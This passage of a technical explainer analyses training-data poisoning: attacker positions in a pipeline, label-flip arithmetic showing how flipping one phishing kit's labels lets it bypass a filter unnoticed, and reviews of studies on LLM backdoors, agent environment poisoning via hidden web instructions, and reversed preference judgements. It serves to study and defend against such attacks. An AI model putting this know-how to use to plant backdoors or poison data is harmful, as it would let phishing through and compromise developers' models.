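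An intruder could also choose which pages to change. NIST describes attacks on a "subpopulation", a group of examples with something in common, such as all the pages that impersonate one bank. The larger the group, the more examples the attacker has to poison. An intruder who can search the stored records can find those pages and change only their labels, while an outsider has no reliable way to reach them.

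A language model's pretraining data has no separate labels, so the intruder has much less of an advantage over the outsider. The intruder can still get more documents into the training set, place them in chosen sources and delete documents that contradict them, but the outsider can teach the model the same falsehood.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, also covers the labelling stage. Its entry on data poisoning describes an attacker changing the labels that an outside labelling service produces for a private dataset. Mercor is one company that provides such labelling.

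An attacker can sometimes control labels without breaking into anything. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* describes an attacker who alters a public dataset, or creates a new one, and publishes it. This attacker can set every label but has to persuade a model builder to choose the dataset, whereas an intruder changes one the builder already uses.

### What control of the training run adds

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An intruder who can change the training program or the finished weights has ways to alter the model that do not involve the stored dataset:

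- **Labels at load time.** The intruder adds code that switches some labels from "phishing" to "benign" as the program reads them. The model learns the false labels, but the stored records remain correct, and anyone who checks them will find nothing wrong.
- **The training method.** NIST cites an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a model during training so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. By manipulating the randomness, an attacker can make the model worse at recognising chosen categories. All the data and labels stay as they were.
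- **The weights.** The intruder edits the finished model's weights or trains it further on their own examples, then replaces the original file.

NIST separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its weights. It also lists control of the source code as a separate capability. Flipping a label in storage is data poisoning and editing a weight is model poisoning, but switching labels at load time is harder to classify, because the attacker needs control of the code and yet the model learns exactly what it would have learned from poisoned data.

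The MITRE categories overlap more. *Poison Training Data* covers changes to data or labels, whether the attacker makes them through a supplier or after breaking into the system. *Poison AI Model* covers changing weights directly, interfering with the training process and training a model on poisoned data. A label flip in a compromised scraper could appear under both. Someone counting incidents by these categories can't tell from a report of a "poisoned model" whether the attacker ever reached the training run.

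Software dependencies also complicate this boundary. NIST includes third-party libraries under source code control only when they are part of the machine-learning algorithm's source code. A malicious library could change how the model learns if it ran in the training program, but in a scraper it could change only the data, unless it also gave the attacker a way into the training system. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platforms to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, so a break-in at a scraper belongs partly in those, while its effect on the model belongs in NIST's machine-learning taxonomy.

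MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* covers hardware, data and its labels, AI software and the model in a single entry. It says that an attacker who compromises one of these sometimes needs further access to complete the attack, as someone with a stolen read-only storage key would.

### How the positions compare

| | Web page | Scraper or stored records | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | What any web user has, sometimes plus a purchased domain | Permission to write where the pipeline creates or stores records | Permission to change training code, settings or model files |
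| Precision | Controls the text, but rarely whether it reaches the dataset | Can choose individual records, and their labels if the access extends to them | Can choose labels, code or weights, and can test the result |
| Knowledge of the model | None necessary | None necessary for label flips | Usually some knowledge of the code or model |
| Delay | Until the next collection and then the next training run | Until the next training run | None, or until the current run ends |
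| Reach | Any dataset that collects the page | Any model trained on the records, including later versions | The affected model and any built from it; more if several runs share the changed code |
| Traces | Public comments, edit histories, domain registrations | Altered records, storage and access logs | Altered code or model files, training logs |
| Who could notice | Site owners, moderators, dataset builders | Data engineers, people who audit labels | Training engineers, people who test the model |

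These attacks differ in large part in how much the attacker has to know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if they have little or none, and gray-box if they have something in between. NIST classes label flipping as a simple black-box strategy. The commenter in Graf and colleagues' study knows little more, although such an attacker could test comments with publicly available filtering tools. Making useful changes to weights or training code usually requires a better understanding of the system, and an intruder who lacks it may break the model, which its developers would notice.

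*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats what an attacker can see separately from what they can change. This distinction is helpful for pipelines because someone with read-only access to a training system could learn which records it uses and how it filters them, then post comments or alter records through a different route, with much better odds of success than an ordinary outsider.

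The strongest reason to attack data instead of a training run is that the same data can be used to train many developers' models. Common Crawl supplied all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two well-known training datasets, and 97% of those available for Dolma 3. A comment that entered the archive could therefore reach models from otherwise unrelated developers, although each developer's filters could still remove it. An intruder in a company's private phishing pipeline would reach fewer developers but might affect every new version of the company's filter.

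Poisoned records can also outlast the attacker's access. Suppose a company retrains its phishing filter each month, and an intruder flips some labels in January and loses access in February. The March filter and every later one will still learn from those labels until someone corrects or removes the records. If the intruder had instead edited the weights of the January filter, training the February one from scratch with clean code would have removed the change. The altered weights would carry over, however, if the company continued training the old model each month instead of starting again.

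The documented cases of poisoning show why regular retraining attracts attackers. NIST reports that attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, so that other malicious messages would get through. In another case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and caused that family to be misclassified. Neither attack required a break-in, because the attackers submitted examples through public channels and relied on the systems to keep learning from them.

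Delay also makes it harder to poison a model through a web page comment. The attacker may have to wait for a crawler to collect the comment, then for someone to build a dataset and for someone else to train on it. Meanwhile, the site owner may delete the comment or the dataset builder may change the filters. The attacker may never find out whether the attack worked, whereas an intruder in a training run can see the result within that run and correct mistakes.

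Outside attacks often leave public traces, but not where model developers are likely to look. A Wikipedia editor may revert a false claim without knowing that a snapshot has preserved it, and a model developer who has the snapshot may never look at the article's edit history. Similarly, with comment spam, thousands of site owners might each delete one strange comment without realising that it belonged to a campaign.

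When an attacker changes stored records, investigators have easier access to the evidence. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible. This can work only if the developer has kept the examples the model learned from. If an intruder switched labels as the data was loaded for training, the stored records would still have the correct labels, and investigators would have to examine the training code.

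Even then, they might struggle to prove what had happened. A developer could in principle repeat the run with trusted code and compare the models, but NIST notes that the randomness in machine-learning algorithms makes them difficult to verify. Two untampered runs may produce somewhat different weights, so a difference alone would not prove tampering.

### When the training run is the better target

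Poisoning through data has wide reach, but an attacker can't be sure it will work. Builders may filter out the poisoned records, leave them out of the training sample, or outweigh them with correct examples. Later training may also weaken what the model learned from them, as Graf and colleagues found with planted comments. An attacker who needs a particular model to accept a particular phishing page as safe would do better with access to the model's weights, because they could test the altered model on that page before putting it back.

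NIST says that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but it also says that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of public training data. Both can be true. As the domain prices show, an attacker can get false material into a dataset cheaply. Whether that material makes a model behave as the attacker wants also depends on what else is in the data and how the developer trains on it.

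Some attackers may not care about a precise effect. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes manipulation meant to make a dataset less useful, reduce trust in it and waste its users' time on corrections. An intruder in a scraper could achieve this with a few visible errors, even if no model ever trained on them, because the operator would then have reason to doubt every record written during the break-in.

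People often argue that attackers will target scrapers because they are easier to break into than training systems. A scraper has to connect to strangers' websites, and some operators run it as a service that other machines can reach, while a training system can work with much less exposure to the internet. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how operators usually set up these systems, not on measured rates of break-ins. If a company isolates its scraper carefully but lets many employees change its training code, the training system would be easier to break into.

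The comparison also assumes that each position requires its own break-in. At Hugging Face, a single shared credential carried full administrative rights. If a company protected its records, training code and models with one such credential, an intruder who stole it could change all three. They could flip labels if they wanted the error to return each time the company retrained, or edit weights if they wanted an immediate change that they could test. Even if the company found that the intruder had entered through the scraper, it would not know which method they had used, so it would have to check everything the credential could change.

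## What a classifier learns when phishing is labelled benign

A phishing classifier usually gives each page a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the page is phishing. The filter blocks pages that score above a chosen threshold. In effect, the model learns what share of similar training pages are labelled "phishing". If 90 of every 100 training pages of a certain kind carry that label, a well-trained model will give a new page of that kind a score of about 0.9. False "benign" labels lower the score, and the damage depends more on which pages are mislabelled than on how many.

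### Flips spread at random

Suppose an intruder changes the label on a share *r* of the phishing records, choosing them at random, and leaves the benign records alone. Let *p* be the true probability that a page with certain features is phishing. A record of such a page still carries the label "phishing" only if the page really is phishing (probability *p*) and the intruder did not pick it (probability 1 − *r*). The model therefore learns the score

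(1 − *r*) × *p*

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the page only if this product is greater than 0.5, which means that

*p* > 1 / (2(1 − *r*))

| Share of phishing records flipped | True probability above which the filter blocks | Score of a page that is 90% likely to be phishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.526 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.625 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.833 | 0.54 |
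| 50% | 1 | 0.45 |

With 20% of the phishing labels flipped to benign, the filter starts to pass borderline pages, whose true probability of being phishing is between 0.5 and 0.625, but it still blocks clear-cut phishing. At 50%, even a page that is certain to be phishing scores only 0.5, so the filter blocks almost nothing.

Filters that block only at high confidence, as commercial filters tend to, fail with far fewer flipped labels. For a threshold *t*, the filter blocks only if *p* > *t*/(1 − *r*). If an operator sets *t* to 0.9 to keep false alarms very rare, flipping 10% of the phishing labels stops nearly all blocking.

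Random flips have a drawback for the attacker because they multiply every score by the same number, which leaves the order of the pages unchanged. An operator who learned that *r* was 20% could restore the filter's original decisions by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

Some operators would correct the problem without knowing about it, for example by choosing the threshold that catches 90% of the pages labelled "phishing" in a test set. If the intruder has flipped labels at random in the test set too, the pages still labelled "phishing" are a fair sample of all phishing pages, so the filter really does catch about 90%. An operator who instead chooses the threshold by precision, the share of blocked pages that are phishing, would count every blocked page with a flipped label as a false alarm. At *r* = 20%, a filter that never made a mistake would seem to be right in only 80% of its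 blocks, and the operator might raise the threshold and let more phishing through.

This derivation assumes that the model estimates probabilities well, that the flips don't depend on the page's content, and that nobody flips benign labels. If a share *s* of benign records is labelled "phishing", the learned score is (1 − *r*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*). When *r* and *s* are equal and below 0.5, a page scores above 0.5 exactly when its true probability is above 0.5, as it would with clean labels. An experiment that flips labels in both directions can therefore understate the effect of flipping them in only one.

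### Flips aimed at one phishing kit

Many phishing pages come from kits. A kit is a complete, packaged phishing website that criminals can often download for free or buy on dark-web markets, as Dalton and colleagues explain. Pages built from the same kit tend to share much of their code, so a classifier can learn to recognise them as a group.

Suppose an intruder can flip 500 labels in a training set of 1,000,000 records. The set includes 100,000 phishing pages, 500 of which come from one kit.

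If the intruder picks the records to flip at random from all the phishing records, *r* is 0.5% and the filter now blocks pages whose true probability of being phishing is above about 0.503. Two or three of the flips will probably fall on pages from the kit, which lowers the kit's score from 1 to about 0.995. These changes are too small for anyone to notice, including the intruder.

If the intruder flips the labels on the 500 records from the kit instead, every example of that kit in the training set is labelled "benign". The formula still holds, but *r* is now 100% for the kit and zero for everything else. The model learns to classify phishing from this kit as benign, so anyone who uses the kit can get past the filter.

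The filter's overall accuracy falls by at most 0.05 percentage points, or 500 more errors in 1,000,000 records. If it used to catch 90% of all phishing pages, including 90% of those from the kit, it now catches 89.55%. If the intruder has also flipped the kit's labels in the test set, measured accuracy doesn't fall, because the test counts "benign" as the correct answer for those pages.

The intruder needs to flip only 250 of the 500 labels. That lowers the kit's score to 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.5, the filter no longer blocks it. Random flipping would take about 50,000 flips to have the same effect on the kit, and by then the filter would also miss nearly all other phishing pages.

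A real classifier would not separate the kit from everything else so neatly. It also learns from 99,500 other phishing pages, many of which push the kit's score back up because they share features with it, such as a password form beside a bank's logo on an unrelated domain. A simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature can make an exception for the kit only if the kit has enough features of its own. A larger model can learn a narrower exception. The false labels may also lower the scores of similar kits, letting through more phishing than the attacker intended. The arithmetic can't measure how strong these effects are.

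Researchers have also studied more elaborate ways to choose which records to mislabel. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes a method that looks for the label flips that raise a classifier's overall error the most. Checking every combination would take too long, so the method picks records one at a time, each time taking the one that does the most damage. Zhao and colleagues describe another optimisation method whose flips also work against models the attacker cannot inspect. An attacker who only wants one phishing kit to pass has an easier job, because they only need to find the pages that came from it.

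Qiu calls control over labels a "possibly overly strong" assumption, but an intruder in the import program has exactly that control.

### When another feed supplies the same kit

Now suppose that the builder also takes phishing reports from an honest feed, and that this feed supplies *m* further pages from the kit, all correctly labelled. With all 500 of the original records flipped, the kit's score becomes

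*m* / (500 + *m*)

The score is 0.17 with 100 honest records, and the filter still lets the kit through. With 1,500, the score rises to 0.75 and the filter blocks the kit again. For the filter to block the kit, the honest feed has to supply more than 500 records if the threshold is 0.5, or more than 4,500 if it is 0.9.

Other feeds may be too small to offset the flipped labels. In the dataset that Çolhak and colleagues built, about 92% of the phishing scans came from OpenPhish. If the kit's pages were split in the same proportion and an intruder flipped the labels on the 500 from the main feed, the other sources would supply only about 41 correctly labelled pages. The kit's score would then be less than 0.08.

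The feeds may also list the same addresses, in which case the result depends on how the merging program handles conflicting labels. If it uses the larger feed's label, as one phishing pipeline does with its larger and newer dataset, the false label is kept. If it discards records whose labels conflict, the kit may be missing from the training set, and the classifier's score for it will depend on how much it resembles other phishing. If it labels an address phishing whenever any feed does, the attack fails, but one feed's benign label can no longer correct another's false alarm.

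Adding more feeds helps only if their labels are independent. Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, warned fellow antivirus makers that they were receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious reports a month. Some of these attacks poisoned the companies' data sources, and others exploited how the companies shared samples. When one company copies another's verdict, it adds a record to the dataset but no new evidence. And if a single import program writes the labels for every feed, an intruder who controls that program can flip all of them.

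### Experiments with flipped labels

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested label flips aimed at one group on classifiers built from language models. These classifiers sorted security alerts rather than phishing pages. They were built from two freely available models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. Karlsen and Eilertsen restricted each model to answering "benign" or "malicious" and trained it to choose correctly.

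The clean dataset had 1,000 made-up alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them benign and 150 malicious. For the poisoned version, Karlsen and Eilertsen added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled "benign". They kept another 100 of her malicious alerts for testing.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on the validation set | Alice's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
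| Llama 3.1 | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Clean labels | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Clean labels | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models missed all of Alice's test alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret this as a hidden blind spot in a model that otherwise seems improved, since 82.7% is far better than the untrained models' results.

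The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the poisoned models called everything benign. The untrained Qwen3 called all of Alice's alerts malicious. If it did the same with every alert in the validation set, its score of 17.3% is the share of alerts that were malicious. A model that called all the same alerts benign would then score 82.7%, as both poisoned models did. This doesn't prove that they had stopped detecting malicious alerts, because Karlsen and Eilertsen may have used different alerts for different rows. They also don't report how often the poisoned models missed malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the models called everything benign.

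The design makes this explanation plausible. The 100 false labels covered 40% of all the malicious alerts in the poisoned dataset. Even if the model had ignored Alice's name, that many flips would have raised the true probability of being malicious that an alert needed for detection to about 0.83. The experiment therefore mixes the effect of flipping many labels with the effect of flipping one user's labels. A fairer test would flip the same number of labels across all users in one run and for a single user in another, in a dataset large enough for 100 flips to be a small share.

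Karlsen and Eilertsen acknowledge that their alerts were simplified and all had the same structure. A user's name in a fixed field is also an easier cue to learn than the shared code of a phishing kit. So the experiment is good evidence that a small language model will learn to dismiss malicious alerts when enough of them are mislabelled, but weak evidence that it will do so for one group while working normally for the rest, as the attacker in the 500-record example needs.

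Older experiments used simpler classifiers, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees*, Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues (2024) trained random forests to recognise malicious web addresses. They flipped 2–5% of the labels, both from malicious to benign and from benign to malicious, and report attack success rates of 50–65%. On one dataset, the success rate was 57% with 4% of labels flipped and 61% with 5%.

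These success rates probably measure something narrower than the share of malicious addresses that got through. On the same dataset, the forest's accuracy on its training records was still 96.1% with 4% of the labels flipped and 95.2% with 5%, a drop about equal to the share of labels flipped. If more than half of the malicious addresses were getting through, accuracy would normally be much lower.

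Nowroozi and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment with random flips, in which a random forest lost little accuracy until 12.5% of the data was poisoned, and more after that. The derivation for random flips predicts the same general pattern, with a small loss at first and a much larger one later.

Some well-known results concern different attacks. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless by causing it to block legitimate mail. The attack did not depend on false labels. Qiu's survey lists a similar attack on SpamBayes under "label flipping", but the attacker's messages were spam and were labelled "spam", so it is clean-label poisoning under the definitions used here.

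The phrase "data poisoning" can also mislead. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained spam filters built on the older language models GPT-2 and BERT with one collection of messages and tested them on another. They call this a simulated poisoning attack, but they changed no labels, so their results show how badly a filter performs on unfamiliar mail.

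### Attempts to corrupt real filters

Spammers have tried to train Gmail's filter to treat spam as legitimate. Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

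This is the closest real case to flipping phishing labels to "benign". The spammers tried to get harmful messages through by changing how the emails were labelled, without changing the emails themselves. Bursztein does not report whether any attempt worked, so the case shows that attackers consider such labels worth corrupting, but not that a large filter learned from the false ones.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any one user or small group. If each account can contribute at most ten labels, an attacker needs 50 accounts to add 500 false ones. This makes the attack harder, though he also describes black-market forums that routinely sell accounts. The limit doesn't stop an intruder in the import program, who doesn't need accounts. He also suggests testing each new classifier on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content before release. This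 should expose heavy random label flipping, but it would miss flips aimed at one phishing kit unless the set included pages from that kit.

In the VirusTotal case, the labels were wrong in the other direction, although the usual short description, that someone caused a ransomware family to be misclassified, could suggest that ransomware passed as harmless. According to MITRE, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time, all with the same build time and code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that the uploader had used a tool that rewrites a program's code to turn one original file into many variants.

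Antivirus companies classified the variants as ransomware even though they did not always run. According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the entry, most of them would not run. These labels erred towards "malicious", because files that don't run can't encrypt data. A classifier trained on them might raise more false alarms, but the case gives no reason to think it would let more ransomware through. MITRE lists the uploader as unknown and gives no measurement of what any model learned from the files.

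Even if a classifier learns to label a phishing page benign, the page may not reach the user. Gmail combines several classifiers with other checks, such as a sender's reputation. MITRE records a 2022 case in which phishing sites used altered brand logos to get past one model in a commercial phishing detector, and the detector's other components still caught them. Those attackers changed their pages rather than the training data, but other components could also catch pages that a classifier misses because of poisoned labels. A reputation check that doesn't learn from the poisoned records would be unaffected, but several classifiers trained on those records could all learn the same mistake.

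### Wrong labels without an attacker

Phishing datasets contain many wrong labels that nobody planted. Dalton and colleagues found rejection rates of 65.5% and 43.8% among the phishing records in two older datasets. These rates include records with no page code, which are not necessarily mislabelled, but records that failed because of their titles or in manual inspection still make up about 59% of the phishing records in the first dataset and 38% in the second.

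The true figures may be higher, since a person spent only about an hour inspecting each dataset. Dalton and colleagues estimate that a complete inspection would have left about 3,200 of the 27,280 phishing records (12%) in the worse dataset and about 8,400 of 26,687 (31%) in the other. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the inspector started with the largest groups of similar pages, and error pages are especially likely to form large groups since they look much alike.

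Most of these mistakes come from takedowns, cloaking and scripts that the scraper did not run. After a takedown, the scraper may store a removal notice or the legitimate site that the attacker had broken into. Other records hold only a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to check that a visitor is human.

Dalton and colleagues also warn about "staleness", by which they mean old datasets. Even a correctly labelled phishing page from several years ago may teach a classifier little about current attacks. A feed that reports addresses late causes a different problem, because the page is more likely to have disappeared by the time the scraper arrives.

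The harm caused by a delay varies with the type of fraud. In *From Reports to Insights* (2026), Vansteenhuyse, Musaev and Desmet revisited malicious sites that Belgian users had reported five months earlier and found 52.3% still online. The original content was still up on 68.4% of sites promoting fraudulent share investments and 36.3% of fake shops.

Nearly all of these errors put harmless content under the label "phishing". In the worse of the two older datasets, 12,715 phishing records and 5,018 benign ones had titles typical of failed fetches. A classifier trained on that dataset would learn that such a page has about a 72% chance of being phishing. In the other dataset, the figure is about 90%. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter trained on either would tend to block ordinary error pages. Its score in a test on the same data would also be too high, because flagging pages that contain only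 "404 Not Found" would count as detecting phishing.

These errors do not offset an attacker's flips, even though they mislabel pages in the opposite direction. They raise the scores of error pages and removal notices, but not the score of a phishing kit whose records an intruder has labelled "benign". They are also in a different part of the dataset, so a careful check of the records labelled phishing would not find phishing pages labelled benign.

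Phishing can also end up among the benign records by accident. Dalton and colleagues found that the most common domains in phishing addresses often belong to legitimate services that let anyone publish a page, such as Vercel and Blogspot. A dataset builder who labels everything on a well-known domain as benign could therefore mislabel phishing pages.

Reports from the public are much less accurate than a vetted feed. Vansteenhuyse and colleagues examined 20,724 reachable websites that people had reported to a Belgian anti-fraud service on a single day. They judged 56.1% benign, only 4.6% clearly malicious, and 20.5% probably fraudulent sites with adult content. They could not classify the remaining 19%. Many of the benign sites came from newsletters and advertisements that people apparently just did not want. Others were genuine login pages for banks and government services. They warn against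 using such reports as training labels without extensive checking, since a builder who labelled every reported site "phishing" would mislabel more than half of them.

Cleaning the data can reduce the number of labels an intruder must flip in a targeted attack. Of the sites that Vansteenhuyse and colleagues could not classify, 1,600 showed a CAPTCHA and 1,175 showed a blank page. They suspect that many were cloaking, and note that removing such sites biases a dataset towards simpler campaigns. The best-hidden campaigns would then have the fewest correctly labelled records. If only 20 pages from a campaign remained after cleaning, an intruder could lower its score to 0.5 by flipping ten labels.

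## What mislabelled examples do to a language model

False labels mislead a classifier by outnumbering correct labels on similar pages. In the best-known result on language models, 250 planted documents had the same effect in a small training set as in one more than twenty times larger. A fixed number of flipped phishing labels probably wouldn't work equally well in both, because the planted documents all contained a trigger that ordinary text lacks, while a flipped label usually has to compete with correct ones.

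### Pretraining on documents that share a trigger

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random and trained each combination of model size and number of poisoned documents three times. Extra runs on half or twice the usual text brought the total to 72 models.

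Each poisoned document began with a piece of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (a fixed string of characters) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. To test this, the team measured how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 on their scale means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with increases above 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

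The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, about 1/22 of that share, for the largest model. The attack worked equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues also tried a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, possibly because it has to learn the pattern over several updates. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

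The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the team's largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. None of the pretraining experiments planted a false claim without a trigger.

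### What later training removes

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour and followed it through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that acts for its user, here by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

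The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. This measure is generous, since a chance of about 8% per attempt could produce the same figure. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Both rates rose with model size. On similar tasks without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

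The rare-string backdoor became much weaker with fewer poisoned documents. In single training runs of the largest model, its success rate fell from 20% with roughly 500,000 documents to 1.4% with 2,500. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to make a model produce gibberish, so the weak result with 2,500 shows that 250 is not enough for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of training text fixed, so their results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text matters.

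Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it, with success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% for the file-path trigger. A web page that falsely describes an address as a bank's sign-in page also makes its claim in prose, so it might affect an agent's later actions as well as its answers.

Graf and colleagues tested poisoning without a trigger by planting comments that claimed one company was better than another. They used three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then instruction-tuned the models on requests and answers that contained no poison. For each pair, they used 20 new comparisons to measure how often the model preferred the company the planted comments favoured.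 The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poisoned, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% poisoned, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
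| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it at the highest poison rate, while the largest kept 14% at that rate and 18% to 21% at the two lower ones. With so few test comparisons, a remaining difference of two or three points could be due to chance. When the comments were plain text without labels such as "Q" and "A", the largest model showed no remaining preference for the attacker's company after tuning.

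The triggered command survived later training better in larger models, while the untriggered preference mostly disappeared in them. One plausible explanation is that a model learns from ordinary chat examples to give balanced answers to comparisons in general, but doesn't learn to ignore the trigger because those examples never include it. The two studies also used different models, behaviours and tuning methods, any of which could explain some of the difference.

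### Fine-tuning on false answers and judgements

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and instruction tuning is one form of it. Before the 250-document result, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that 100 poisoned examples in the instruction data were enough to make the language model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

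Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as it had in pretraining. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

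Preference data is closer to labelled phishing data, because each record contains a judgement that an intruder can reverse. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats this reversal as a form of label flipping. Developers often use the judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score well. A backdoor in the reward model can therefore carry over to the language model, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes.

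Without a trigger, the share of reversed judgements determines what the reward model learns. Suppose careful judges would always prefer a warning about a phishing email to an answer calling it safe, and an intruder reverses a share *r* of these judgements. A standard reward model then learns to score the warning higher by

ln((1 − *r*) / *r*)

The warning leads by about 2.2 with 10% of the judgements reversed, but by only 0.4 with 40% reversed. A small advantage in something else the reward model rewards, such as brevity, could then put the false reassurance ahead. At 50% the lead disappears. Adding thousands of judgements about cooking or travel would do little to restore it, since they don't involve phishing.

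False labels should affect a guard model, which checks content and requests for harm, much as they affect a phishing classifier. The alert classifiers that Karlsen and Eilertsen poisoned are similar to guard models. Their training method rewarded the model only for the final token, which was the label, so the model learned the opposite of the correct answer from each falsely labelled record.

### Agents that collect poisoned examples themselves

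Developers increasingly train agents on recordings of other agents. A strong "teacher" model browses websites or uses software tools, a program records its actions, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. The teacher is in effect a scraper that can follow instructions, including any that an attacker has hidden in a page.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called environment poisoning. The researchers hid instructions in some of the web pages and tool results that a teacher model encountered, telling it to send private information to an outside server. Some recordings of the teacher obeying ended up in the student model's training data, so an attacker could have poisoned the data without access to the stored recordings or the training run.

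In the web experiment, other language models labelled each recording with a goal and discarded those that didn't seem to make sense. Even so, 1,242 poisoned examples got through and made up 2.3% of the training data. A second experiment used customer-service tools for an online shop, and 200 of its 4,000 examples were poisoned.

Boisvert and colleagues then gave the students the same hidden instructions. After fine-tuning, the share of tasks in which the students followed them rose from 41% to about 92% for web tasks and from 17% to about 100% for shop tasks. The students also became better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only task performance would have seen an improvement. Part of the increase may come from this general improvement, because the researchers compared the fine-tuned students with the students before fine-tuning, not with students trained on clean recordings.

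In separate tests, the researchers inserted poisoned recordings directly into the shop data. With 80 poisoned recordings, a backdoor worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97%. Further training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks improved its performance by about ten percentage points but left the backdoor almost unchanged. This training never included the trigger, and the reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so it did nothing to discourage the malicious action.

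Before training, a developer could use guard models to look for such recordings. Of the four that the researchers tried, the best caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, and the other three caught fewer than 7%. Even the best would have missed more than 370 examples, and in the direct tests 225 were enough for a backdoor to work at least occasionally.

### Why 250 documents doesn't mean 250 labels

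As with the phishing kit, false labels compete with correct ones on similar pages. With *k* false records and *m* correct ones, a language model will give the false answer a probability of roughly

*k* / (*k* + *m*)

on new pages of that kind.

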